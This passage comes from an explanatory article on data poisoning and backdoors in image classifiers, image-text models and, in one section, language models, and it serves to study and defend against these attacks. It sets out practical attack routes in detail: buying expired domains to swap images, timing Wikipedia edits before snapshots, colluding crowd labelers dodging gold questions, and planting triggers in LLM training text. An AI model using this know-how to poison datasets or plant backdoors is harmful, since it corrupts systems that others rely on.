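| WaNet | Slight warping | 92.89% | 95.38% | 13.18% |
| Average | | 93.02% | 98.00% | 75.25% |

At the higher rate, these networks classify 93% of ordinary images correctly and assign the attacker's chosen label to 98% of images with the trigger. Zhu and colleagues don't report results for a network trained on the original clean dataset, so the closest comparison is with networks trained after their detector had removed nearly all the poison. Those networks averaged 93.21% accuracy. On 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 93% has a standard error of about a quarter of a point, so the difference of 0.19 points could easily be chance.

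In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) report that ten networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 had an average accuracy of 91.61%. Ten networks trained with a small patch on 0.1% of the images averaged 91.59%, with an attack success rate of 99.92%.

Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor because ordinary test images don't contain the trigger. A test set split from the poisoned dataset would be worse, because about 9% of its images would have the square and the label "airplane", and the backdoored network's answer of "airplane" would count as correct.

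### Poisoning with other aims

Availability poisoning, one of the two other aims in NIST's 2025 terminology, succeeds only by lowering overall accuracy, so ordinary testing can reveal it. It also tends to require far more poisoned samples. Zhu and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of CIFAR-10's labels, or 20,000 of them, and their ResNet-18 still scored 61.84%. They meant to imitate honest mistakes, but an attacker who flipped labels at random would produce the same dataset.

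Targeted poisoning is even harder to notice than a backdoor. If the attacker targets a single photo that is among 10,000 test images, misclassifying it lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Measuring attack success rate doesn't help either, since there is no trigger to add to other images. But the attack affects only the images chosen before training, whereas someone with a backdoor can add the trigger to new images for as long as the model is in use.

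### Kinds of trigger

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, write a blended trigger as

$$G(x) = (1 - \lambda)\, x + \lambda\, t,$$

where $x$ is the image, $t$ the trigger pattern and $\lambda$ the weight of the pattern, which can differ from pixel to pixel. A patch is the special case in which $\lambda$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. For the Blended attack, Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 over the whole image and used a Hello Kitty cartoon as the pattern. Where the photo has a brightness of 200 and the cartoon has 50, the result is 185, so the cartoon appears only as a pale ghost.

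The stripes in SIG change each pixel by at most 20 of 255 brightness levels and are almost invisible. In SSBA, a neural network hides a string of text in each image as faint noise that depends on the image. WaNet shifts parts of the picture slightly instead of adding a pattern, as if someone had stretched it unevenly. TrojanNN's patch is plainly visible. Its colours come from a search for pixel values that strongly activate chosen neurons in a network.

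A trigger's visibility to people is a poor guide to how easily a network learns it. With 450 poisoned images, the nearly invisible stripes worked 99.64% of the time and the visible cartoon worked 74% of the time. The stripes may be easy to learn because they are identical in every poisoned image and few photos contain anything so regular. Warping may have needed many more examples because it leaves no fixed pattern of pixels and slightly bent outlines also occur in ordinary pictures. Zhu and colleagues didn't test these explanations.

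Some triggers are real objects. Abbasi and colleagues describe experiments with sunglasses, stickers, T-shirts and Post-it notes. These triggers can work well, but their effect depends on their position, the camera angle and the image quality. An object like sunglasses has another drawback for the attacker, because clean training photos of people wearing them have correct labels and so tend to weaken the backdoor. If the backdoor still works, people who know nothing about it will trigger it by accident.

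### Poisoned images with correct labels

In clean-label poisoning with "airplane" as the target class, every training image with the trigger is a real airplane. The trigger still predicts the label perfectly, but the network can also classify these images from ordinary features such as wings and sky. As described above for label noise, each image pushes up the score for its recorded label in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network already gives to that label. If the ordinary features have brought $p$ to 0.99, the push is only 0.01, and the trigger gains almost no weight. For a ship with the trigger and the label "airplane", the push stays large until the network has learned the trigger or memorised the image.

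Attackers therefore try to make the image's own features less useful. In *label-consistent* attacks, they first distort the airplane with an adversarial perturbation or a generative model, so that it is hard for a network to classify but still looks like an airplane to people. They then add the trigger. If $p$ is only 0.3 without the trigger, the push is 0.7, and the trigger is the most reliable cue. *UltraClean* (Zhao and Lao, 2023) also describes attacks that change an image of the target class very slightly, so that a network extracts features from it that resemble those of another class. A network that learns to call those features "airplane" may then misclassify images of the other class as well.

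An attacker chooses the type of trigger and the labels separately. SIG began as a clean-label attack that added stripes to images of the target class, but Zhu and colleagues added the stripes to images of the other nine classes and changed their labels. Their 99.64% result is therefore not evidence about the original attack.

Huang and colleagues note that clean-label attacks usually work less well and sometimes fail to create a backdoor at all. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues had to poison 5% of the training set for a label-consistent attack to succeed 88.52% of the time, while a dirty-label patch needed only 0.1% of the set poisoned. Each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so the attacker would have to alter half the images in the target class, such as airplanes. On 40 classes from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the label-consistent attack failed even at high poisoning rates.

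Clean-label poisoning can also lower accuracy on ordinary images. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, the label-consistent attack succeeded 86.63% of the time, but the networks classified only 84.26% of ordinary signs correctly. Three other attacks on the same type of network left accuracy at 95% or more. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect would probably have noticed the difference.

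### Mixing correct and wrong labels

An attacker may want the trigger to work on only one class, say to make cats with a patch pass as dogs. Adding the patch to some cats and labeling them "dog" can also make the trigger work on other classes. When Yang and colleagues poisoned 50 images of one CIFAR-10 class this way, the trigger worked on 92% of test images from that class, but it also made the model classify 54% of images from the other classes as the target class. They call this unintended effect *collateral damage*.

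Every training image with the patch has the label "dog", so the patch alone is enough to predict the label. Yang and colleagues' *mixed-label* attack also adds the patch to images from other classes, such as frogs and trucks, and keeps their correct labels. The patch then predicts "dog" only when the image shows a cat, so the network has to learn the combination of cat and patch.

| Correctly labeled images with the patch | Attack success rate | Collateral damage | Clean accuracy |
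|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% | 54.3% | 91.8% |
| 25 | 93.6% | 29.3% | 91.1% |
| 50 | 92.1% | 24.6% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 87.1% | 12.5% | 90.6% |
| 150 | 88.9% | 11.8% | 90.9% |

All five rows also include the 50 mislabeled images. Adding 50 correctly labeled images cuts collateral damage by more than half without weakening the attack. Adding more reduces the damage further but lowers attack success by a few points. Clean accuracy falls by about one point, more than in the plain attack but still easy to overlook.

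The backdoor also becomes harder to find in the trained network. The study's best detector, which looks for signs of a trigger without seeing the training data, found the backdoor and its target class in 96% of trials with no correctly labeled images and in 46% of trials with 150 such images.

In the last row, only 50 of the 200 poisoned images have a wrong label. The 150 with correct labels make the attack more precise, but on their own they would teach the network only that the patch does not affect the label. If someone found and removed the 50 mislabeled images, the backdoor should therefore disappear. This defense would not work against a purely clean-label attack, because all of its labels are correct.

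### How networks learn poisoned samples

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly a network learns poisoned samples. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, trained a network on each version, and recorded the average loss on the clean and the poisoned images separately. Under every attack, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean images during the first few passes over the data. For six of the nine attacks, it was almost zero after two passes. It fell faster for attacks with a higher success rate and at higher poisoning rates.

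Li and colleagues' explanation is that the backdoor is easier to learn than ordinary classification. A network needs many examples to learn what ships have in common, since they come in different shapes, colours and positions, but the white square is the same in every poisoned image. In effect, the poisoned images form an eleventh class that has hardly any variation and is labelled "airplane".

Networks usually fit accidental label errors later than poisoned images. The small-loss rule, which trains on the samples with the lowest losses, therefore tends to discard mislabeled images but keep poisoned ones.

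Li and colleagues found several exceptions:

- SIG and two attacks that manipulate the network's internal features took longer than two passes. Li and colleagues class SIG as a clean-label attack, so its slower start fits the idea that a network has little need of a trigger when the label is already correct.
- The curves show averages, and some individual poisoned images kept a high loss. This matters because some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so a filter that misses a few dozen may leave the backdoor intact.
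- After about 20 passes, many clean images also have a low loss, and the difference is no longer a reliable guide.

An earlier study found that networks are more accurate on clean samples than on poisoned ones early in training. Li and colleagues, whose networks learned six attacks within two passes, reply that the earlier study tested only simple BadNets attacks. That can't be the whole explanation, because BadNets was one of the six. The two studies may have differed in poisoning rate or other settings. Li and colleagues trained without data augmentation (random changes such as crops and flips) because it weakens backdoors, so their curves may show faster learning than a typical training run would.

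Poisoned samples also stand out in *feature space*. Before assigning a class, a network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and images with similar lists lie close together. Huang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 under BadNets and under a label-consistent attack, then plotted the features in two dimensions. The poisoned images formed their own cluster in both cases. This kind of plot can exaggerate the gaps between groups, but Yang and colleagues also found a separation when they measured similarity directly. They compared images on the features typical of the target class, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. In the BadNets networks, clean images of the target class had an average similarity of 0.56 to one another, while patched images from other classes had an average similarity of only 0.32 to them. The network classifies a patched ship as an airplane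 even though its features don't resemble an airplane's.

The separation is less clear for some triggers. For Bpp, an attack that subtly reduces the number of colours in an image, the two similarities were 0.73 and 0.63. Some attackers also try to remove the separation. Adaptive-Blend makes the poisoned images stand out less by adding correctly labeled images that contain the trigger pattern, and it still succeeded 90.56% of the time in Yang and colleagues' tests.

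The cluster also depends on the labels. When Huang and colleagues trained a network without labels, by teaching it to recognise altered versions of the same picture, the poisoned images lay close to their true class, with ships bearing a white square mostly among other ships. The alterations damage many triggers, and without labels nothing in training links the square to airplanes.

### Poisoning rate and number of images

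Yang and colleagues searched for the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack succeeds about 90% of the time. The table gives some of their rates, with the approximate number of images in brackets. The trigger in these attacks is meant to work on images of every class.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | GTSRB (39,209 images) | TinyImageNet subset (20,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.1% (50) | 0.1% (39) | 1.0% (200) |
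| Faint chessboard pattern | 0.5% (250) | 1.1% (431) | 3.0% (600) |
| One slightly changed pixel (four on TinyImageNet) | 0.5% (250) | 1.1% (431) | 5.0% (1,000) |
| Faint patch | 5.0% (2,500) | 0.5% (196) | 10.0% (2,000) |
| Warping | 5.0% (2,500) | 5.0% (1,960) | 5.0% (1,000) |

These are rough minimums. The patch on CIFAR-10 worked on 99.92% of images, so fewer than 50 poisoned images would probably have been enough for a 90% success rate. The warping attack on the same dataset reached only 84.46%.

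The trigger's design also affects how often the attack succeeds. Zhu and colleagues' white square succeeded 91.83% of the time with 450 images, less often than Yang and colleagues' randomly coloured patch did with 50. Clean images are less likely to contain a patch of random colours than plain white, which may explain the difference, though the two teams also trained their networks differently.

For large datasets, it matters whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of samples. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every size with 250 poisoned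 documents, but 100 were not enough.

Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The smallest model normally trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12 \times 10^9} = 0.0035\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \times 10^9} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

The backdoor worked about equally well even though the poisoned share fell by a factor of more than 20. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. When they varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

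We have good reason to expect something similar with images, because in the simplified model above, only images that contain the trigger change $b$. Another million clean photos without the square would not directly strengthen or weaken the backdoor. But for a trigger like warping, which resembles ordinary variation in photos, extra clean images could well weaken it.

The number 250 doesn't carry over to images. It applies to one behaviour in text models, producing gibberish, which may be easier to learn than other behaviours. Language models are also usually trained on most documents only once or a few times during this stage, whereas Yang and colleagues passed over their images 100 times, so 50 poisoned images gave the network 5,000 chances to learn the trigger. Their results don't settle the question for images, because their three datasets differ in content, number of classes and the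 network trained on them, as well as in size. The smallest dataset needed the most patched images.

Image-text models have been the most worrying case because they learn from enormous web collections. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Carlini and Terzis planted a backdoor in such a model by poisoning 300 of the three million captioned images in its dataset, or 0.01%. Making the model misclassify one chosen image took only three poisoned pairs. With a collection of five billion pairs, an attacker would need to poison 500,000 if the attack depends on the share of data poisoned, but only 300, or 0.000006% of the data, if it depends on the number.

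## How poisoned samples get into crowdsourced and scraped datasets

In most of the experiments above, the attacker edits the training set directly. A real attacker has to get altered images or labels into a dataset that someone else is building, and usually controls either the image or its label, but not both.

| What the attacker does | Controls the image? | Controls the label or caption? |
|---|---|---|
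| Buys an expired web domain that a published dataset still links to | yes | no |
| Edits a public page just before someone copies the site | yes, briefly | yes, briefly |
| Labels images for pay | no | yes |
| Writes misleading captions for genuine pictures | no | yes |
| Posts altered pictures with captions online | yes | yes |

Posting pictures online gives attackers the most control, but they have to guess which pages a dataset's makers will collect. Attackers can also do damage by changing only the captions, as in *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), an attack on image-text models. The paper reports that attacks on a single image stop improving at about 35 poisoned captions.

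### Changing images after a dataset is published

LAION-5B's makers publish a list of web addresses and captions rather than the pictures themselves, which would fill several hundred terabytes. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the pictures from the original websites. This saves storage and avoids some copyright and privacy problems, but whoever controls a website can change a picture after the list is published. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *split-view poisoning* for an attack that exploits this, because the dataset's makers and a later downloader get different pictures from the same address.

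An attacker can take over a website's addresses without breaking into it, because owners only rent their domain names. When an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and decide what every address under it returns. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets. They did this from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They kept the expired domains that a registrar offered for sale and ranked them by images per dollar.

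With $1,000 per dataset, an attacker could have bought control of 0.02% to 0.79% of the images. A table in the same paper gives slightly lower figures, as lower bounds. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large collections of captioned images, which is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M. Carlini and Terzis needed only 300 for a backdoor in a smaller dataset.

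The last column below multiplies the table's lower bounds by the size of each dataset.

| Dataset | Year | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000, at least | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
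| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

Old datasets have more expired domains, so an attacker can buy control of a larger share of their images. But if the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share, as experiments on language models suggest, large recent datasets are better value for money. Even a new dataset can be vulnerable. COYO-700M's makers took nearly a year to collect its image addresses, and on the day they published the list, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of the images for under $1,000.

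The attack only affects people who download the pictures after the attacker buys the expired domains. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset, returned an error for every picture and logged the requests. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on those domains, and found more than 800 downloads. CC-3M, by then over four years old, was downloaded at least 29 times a month.

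### Choosing images to fit fixed captions

Someone who buys a domain controls only the images, because the published list fixes the captions. But the buyer can read the captions before choosing which domains to buy.

Carlini and colleagues poisoned their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they found 1,000 image-caption pairs whose caption contained the class name, such as "apple", and whose image was hosted on a cheap expired domain. They replaced all 1,000 images with a single unrelated image and trained an OpenCLIP model on the altered dataset. The model assigned that image to the intended class in 60% of cases, although each attack changed only 0.00025% of the dataset. In a second test, they paired harmless images with captions that the dataset had marked as unsafe. The safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion then classified about 90% of those images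 as pornographic or otherwise unsuitable.

These attacks each target one picture, but a domain's new owner could attempt a backdoor in the same way. The owner would control only the images, but could still choose whether they match their captions. If the captions mention airplanes, supplying photos of ships with a white square would be dirty-label poisoning, while supplying subtly altered photos of airplanes would be clean-label poisoning.

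LAION compared the pictures with their captions before the attacker bought the domain, so that check doesn't prevent this. A downloader would have to repeat the comparison on the new pictures, and the comparison would catch the ships more easily than the airplanes.

### Editing a page before a snapshot

Some datasets are *snapshots*, copies of a whole site at one time. Wikipedia editors undo most vandalism quickly, but if the copying software reaches a page before they do, the vandalism stays in the snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term *frontrunning* for timing an edit to exploit this.

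The timing is easier than it sounds. Wikipedia copies its English articles twice a month in a fixed order, which takes nearly a day. If $t_0$ is the time when the copying starts and $t_i$ the time when it reaches article $i$, then

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_i^{\text{prev}} - t_0^{\text{prev}}),$$

where "prev" refers to the previous snapshot. This estimate was usually right to within half an hour. About a third of reverted edits stay up for more than an hour, so a well-timed edit has a fair chance of surviving. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles, and a median of 8.2% in the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves, and they admit that limits on editing and blocked accounts would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

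All of these measurements concern text. To frontrun an image dataset, an attacker would need a site where anyone can change pictures or captions, and would have to predict when it will be copied. Anyone can change the pictures and captions in a Wikipedia article, so a snapshot that included both could contain any kind of poisoned pair. But the large image datasets are mostly lists of web addresses, and each user chooses when to download the pictures. An attacker would have to predict when the dataset's makers visit a page to compile the list, and the study did not measure how feasible that is. Timing hardly matters for pictures on an expired domain, because the new owner can leave the poisoned versions up for as long as they keep the domain registered.

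### Workers who give wrong labels on purpose

Paid workers can't alter the images, but they may be able to poison a dataset by mislabeling them. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) planted a backdoor by changing 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels, and they give colluding crowd workers as an example of possible attackers.

How much such workers can change depends on the task. ImageNet's workers only accepted or rejected search results, so they could have let a ship into the "airplane" class only if a search for airplanes had returned one. A worker who chooses from a menu of classes can give an image any label on the menu.

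Asking several workers about each image also helps, provided that the platform assigns images at random. Suppose 10% of the workers collude and the majority of three answers decides. The colluders have at least two of the three votes on

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

of the images, or about 1,400 in CIFAR-10. With five workers per image, they have a majority on 0.86%, or about 430. But the attacker in Jha and colleagues' experiment needs particular images, and of any 1,000 chosen in advance, the colluders would control only about 28 with three votes per image. If workers can pick their own tasks, this protection disappears, because two accomplices can simply take the same image. *Social Turing Tests* (2012) already describes majority voting as vulnerable to collusion.

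Methods that estimate each worker's reliability can expose people who lie often. According to *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (2013), skilled workers tend to agree on most tasks, whereas unskilled ones answer more or less arbitrarily. But colluders can agree on false answers too, so agreement doesn't prove honesty. If they lied about only 2% of the images, they would probably look like careful workers.

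Reliability estimates can even help an attacker. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, used a dataset in which 38 people had rated the sentiment of 700 texts on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. One of the methods they attacked takes a weighted average of the ratings, with the weight of worker $u$ given by

$$w_u = \log\frac{\text{total distance of all workers' ratings from the averages}}{\text{distance of worker } u\text{'s ratings from the averages}}.$$

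When fake workers pull the averages towards their own ratings, their ratings count for more and those of honest workers count for less. The average error rose to 93.69 points when malicious workers made up 10% of the total, which means four extra accounts by Fang and colleagues' formula.

This probably overstates the danger to image labels. An extreme rating can move an average a long way, but a false label such as "airplane" counts as only one vote. However, Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which similar methods performed poorly against malicious workers who chose among classes. They also propose two defences that substantially reduce the error in ratings. One divides the workers into groups and takes the median of the groups' averages, and the other removes workers with a suspiciously large influence on the result.

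Many platforms also mix in *gold questions*, test questions to which they already know the answers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A worker who labels 2,500 images would then answer 50 gold questions. A careless worker who gets 20% wrong would fail about ten, but a saboteur who deliberately mislabels 2% of the images would fail about one, which looks like an honest mistake.

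Saboteurs may also be able to recognise the gold questions. Good ones are expensive to write, so platforms reuse them, and a question that many workers keep seeing is probably a test. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a browser plug-in that let workers pool what they had seen and flag likely gold questions. They validated the detection on data from a real platform. In their experiment, workers with the plug-in spent more time on flagged questions but didn't neglect the others, so the quality of their work rose. Those workers weren't trying to do harm, but a saboteur with the same tool could answer the flagged questions correctly and give false answers to the rest.

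Platforms can counter this by automatically generating new gold questions from tasks they have already checked. According to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), people still need to review how the software alters the old tasks.

### Artists who poison their own pictures

Artists poison images more openly than anyone else. Many don't want companies to train image generators on their work, but companies can ignore a website's request not to scrape its pictures. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that makes artists' pictures harmful to train on.

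A text-to-image generator learns from captioned pictures to draw new ones from a written prompt. Shan and colleagues first tried simple mismatches, such as photos of cats with captions about dogs. They further trained three pretrained generators, each on 100,000 new pairs. When they added 1,000 mismatched pairs, more than 90% of attempts to generate the targeted object or style failed.

Nightshade needs fewer images and hides the mismatch. To make a generator draw cats when someone asks for a dog, the tool starts with a real photo of a dog, $x$, and a generated picture of a typical cat, $x^a$. It then looks for a small change $\delta$ that solves

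$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x^a) \rVert^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \text{LPIPS}(\delta) < 0.07.$$

Here $F$ extracts the features that a generator uses, and LPIPS measures how different two pictures look to people. The resulting image still looks like the dog and keeps its dog caption, but its features resemble those of a cat. It is a clean-label sample by the definition used here, although it has no trigger. The poisoned generator draws the wrong thing for an ordinary prompt.

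About 100 such images were enough for the attack to succeed on the three pretrained generators and on one trained from scratch. With 200, the success rate was above 84% on all four, measured by how often a classifier or human judges rejected the generated pictures. Poisoning "dog" also made the generator fail on related words such as "puppy" and "husky", so rephrasing the prompt doesn't help much.

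Shan and colleagues also found that a generator stopped producing meaningful pictures when they poisoned several hundred words at once. The damage was already severe at 250 words with 100 images each. Those 25,000 poisoned images, mixed with 100,000 clean ones, made up a fifth of the new training data, a far larger share than artists could expect to contribute to a web-scale dataset.

Nightshade also needs more poisoned images as the dataset grows. Unlike a backdoor that depends on a white square, a Nightshade attack on "dog" gets weaker with every clean photo of a dog. Against the generator trained from scratch, the attack needed about 2% as many poisoned images as there were clean images related to the word. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million image-caption pairs, about 0.1% of captions contain "dog". If the 2% rule holds at that scale, an attack on "dog" would take at least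 12,000 poisoned images. Rare subjects and styles are much easier to target because they have fewer clean images.

Shan and colleagues tried to filter out poisoned samples by comparing images with their captions. The filter caught 89% of ordinary images with mismatched captions but only 47% of Nightshade images, while also rejecting 10% of clean pairs. They suspect that the models used for this comparison don't rely on the features Nightshade alters. If so, Nightshade images may also do little harm to these models, but the study tested only image generators.

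Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) have since found a much better way to detect these images, which they describe in *LightShed*. Anyone can download Nightshade and make as many examples as they like, so they trained a network on such examples to recognise the tool's changes. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), the network reconstructs only the added pattern $\hat\delta$, and software flags the image if the pattern's entropy (roughly, how much information it contains) passes a threshold. Subtracting the pattern from the image gives a cleaned picture, $x - \hat\delta$.

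Shan and colleagues point out that a company that filters out Nightshade images isn't training on them, which is what the artists wanted. Detection alone might therefore suit the artists, but cleaning the images and training on them anyway defeats Nightshade's purpose. According to the University of Cambridge, Foerster and colleagues published their method as a warning to artists.

Foerster and colleagues report in LightShed that one network can recognise several protection tools, all of which were available to study. A defender would have no examples to train on if an attacker used a private method, so the result doesn't mean that detectors can find clean-label poison in general.

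### Has anyone done it?

When Carlini and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. They also looked for signs of split-view poisoning by searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed since a dataset's release.

Carlini and colleagues had the original CC-3M pictures for comparison. Among the domains that hosted more than ten images, one fitted the pattern of an attack, but its new owner had replaced every picture with an advertisement. Two more looked suspicious because their files no longer matched the originals exactly, but these domains had only lapsed temporarily and re-encoded their pictures. In LAION-400M, 183 million pictures across 4.2 million domains had changed at least slightly by August 2022. The researchers checked a few thousand of those domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and found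 nothing malicious.

This is good evidence against large, crude attacks on these two datasets up to 2022, but weak evidence against small ones. Even if a random sample of 3,000 domains had contained no malicious ones, the true share could still be as high as $3/3{,}000 = 0.1\%$ at the usual 95% confidence level, or 4,200 domains. A handful of domains might be enough for an attacker who needs 1,000 images.

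The search also covered only domains that had changed hands, so it would have missed pictures swapped by a site's original owner or a hacker, and pictures poisoned before LAION collected them. A malicious site could also show normal pictures to most visitors and poisoned ones to dataset downloaders. It could recognize many downloaders by their requests, because about three quarters of those that Carlini and colleagues logged came from the same tool, img2dataset, and contained the same outdated browser name.

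A victim might not notice a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until it sees the trigger. Years without a known incident are therefore little evidence that nobody has planted one, since an attacker could still be waiting to use it.

The evidence for deliberate alteration itself is much stronger. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. By mid-2025, the total for Nightshade and Glaze, an older tool that protects an artist's style, was almost nine million, according to the University of Cambridge. We can't tell from downloads how many altered pictures people posted, let alone how many ended up in a training set, but anyone who scrapes art from the web should expect to collect some.

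The main reason to take secret attacks seriously is therefore that they are cheap and easy. Almost anyone can afford $60 a year, and criminals already buy expired domains to spread malware and steal data. But the attacker also needs a reason to target a model whose training data, release date and eventual use are largely unknown when the domain is for sale.

### Hashes, delays and provenance

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code computed from the exact contents of a file. If a dataset's makers publish the hash of every picture, a downloader can discard any picture whose hash no longer matches. An attacker has no practical way to create a different picture with the same hash, so this check stops split-view poisoning.

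However, even harmless changes to a picture alter its hash. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, in many cases presumably because a website had resized or re-encoded them. A strict check would therefore keep only a third of the dataset. COYO-700M comes with *perceptual hashes*, which stay the same when a picture changes only slightly, but attackers can craft a poisoned picture to match one.

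After Carlini and colleagues contacted the makers of the ten datasets, six added cryptographic hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and four LAION datasets. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to img2dataset for checking hashes. These figures date from 2024 at the latest. Publishing hashes didn't mean that people used them. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes before the study, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each checked them. LAION-400M's makers kept the check optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

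The reviewers of the paper objected that split-view poisoning works only where standard protection is missing, so it reveals no new kind of weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked that protection. Both points seem right. The problem is solved in theory, but it persists because using the protection means losing some data.

Hashes also can't show whether a picture was clean when the makers built the list. A Nightshade image that was already online then will pass the check as long as nobody edits it, and a worker's false label doesn't change the picture's hash.

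Against frontrunning, a site can copy its pages in random order. English Wikipedia's editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism. If the copying took 24 hours and the attacker couldn't predict the order, a single malicious edit would miss the snapshot about

$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 90\%$$

of the time. A site can also wait before releasing the snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors undo about 50% of the bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would cut the vandalism that remains to a fifth. The snapshot would be a day older, which hardly matters for training. Neither measure does much for pages that few people watch, or for changes to a picture that no editor can see.

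A record of *provenance* shows where each image and label came from and when. Once somebody finds a poisoned sample, the developer can look up the domain or worker account behind it and remove everything else from the same source, but the record alone doesn't identify which samples are poisoned. For crowdsourced labels, the record needs to include each worker's individual answers, which many published datasets reduce to a single final label. For web datasets, Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of all addresses, captions and hashes, so that nobody can secretly give different users different versions of the list.

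Another proposed defense is to trust a captioned picture only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the rule would also discard every genuine photo that appears on only one site.

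## Hybrids of poison and label noise

Most crowdsourced and scraped datasets already contain mistakes, so a real poisoning attack would usually produce a hybrid dataset with both poisoned samples and noisy labels. The line between poison and noise also blurs when attackers plant a backdoor by changing only labels, or when a web dataset contains something that works like a backdoor although nobody planted it.

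### Opposite losses

The definitions by Zhu and colleagues work well for a hybrid dataset, because nearly every pair in it fits one formula or the other. Suppose a worker mislabels a ship as "frog", and an attacker then adds the white square and changes the label to "airplane". The attacker's label replaces the worker's mistake, and the pair is now an ordinary poisoned sample. But if the attacker comes first and a worker later changes "airplane" to "horse", the image has a trigger and a wrong label that isn't the target class, so the pair fits neither formula.

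During training, a network tends to learn triggers early and wrong labels late. Suppose 10% of the cats in a dataset have a wrong label, spread evenly over nine other classes. The features that all cats share can then raise the predicted probability of "cat" to 0.9, after which the network can fit the mislabeled cats only by memorising them. The white square can raise the probability of "airplane" close to 1, because every image with the square has that label.

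Now suppose the network has learned both patterns but memorised nothing, and is 99% sure of "airplane" whenever it sees the square. The losses are then about

$$-\log 0.99 \approx 0.01, \qquad -\log 0.9 \approx 0.11, \qquad -\log\frac{0.1}{9} \approx 4.5$$

for a poisoned image, a correctly labeled cat and a mislabeled cat. The two kinds of dirty sample lie on opposite sides of the clean ones.

A small-loss rule therefore removes noisy labels but increases the proportion of poisoned images. The hybrid version of CIFAR-10 has 4,500 poisoned images and 5,000 noisy labels among 50,000 images. If the rule works perfectly and discards the 5,000 noisy labels, all 4,500 poisoned images remain among 45,000, and the poisoning rate rises from 9% to 10%. Anti-Backdoor Learning, the defence by Li and colleagues, instead treats the samples with the lowest losses as poisoned. Discarding the 4,500 samples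 with the lowest losses would remove the poison but raise the noise rate from 10% to 11%.

Removing the samples with the lowest and highest losses would work if the three groups were as far apart as in this calculation, but in real data they are less clearly separated. The next table uses invented losses to show what a network might produce after a few passes over the data.

| Image | Recorded label | Kind of sample | Invented loss |
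|---|---|---|---|
| Truck with a white square | "airplane" | poisoned | 0.02 |
| Ordinary ship | "ship" | clean | 0.40 |
| Truck | "automobile" | noisy label | 1.60 |
| Slightly warped horse | "airplane" | poisoned | 1.90 |
| Ship half hidden by fog | "ship" | clean | 2.10 |
| Frog | "truck" | noisy label | 3.60 |

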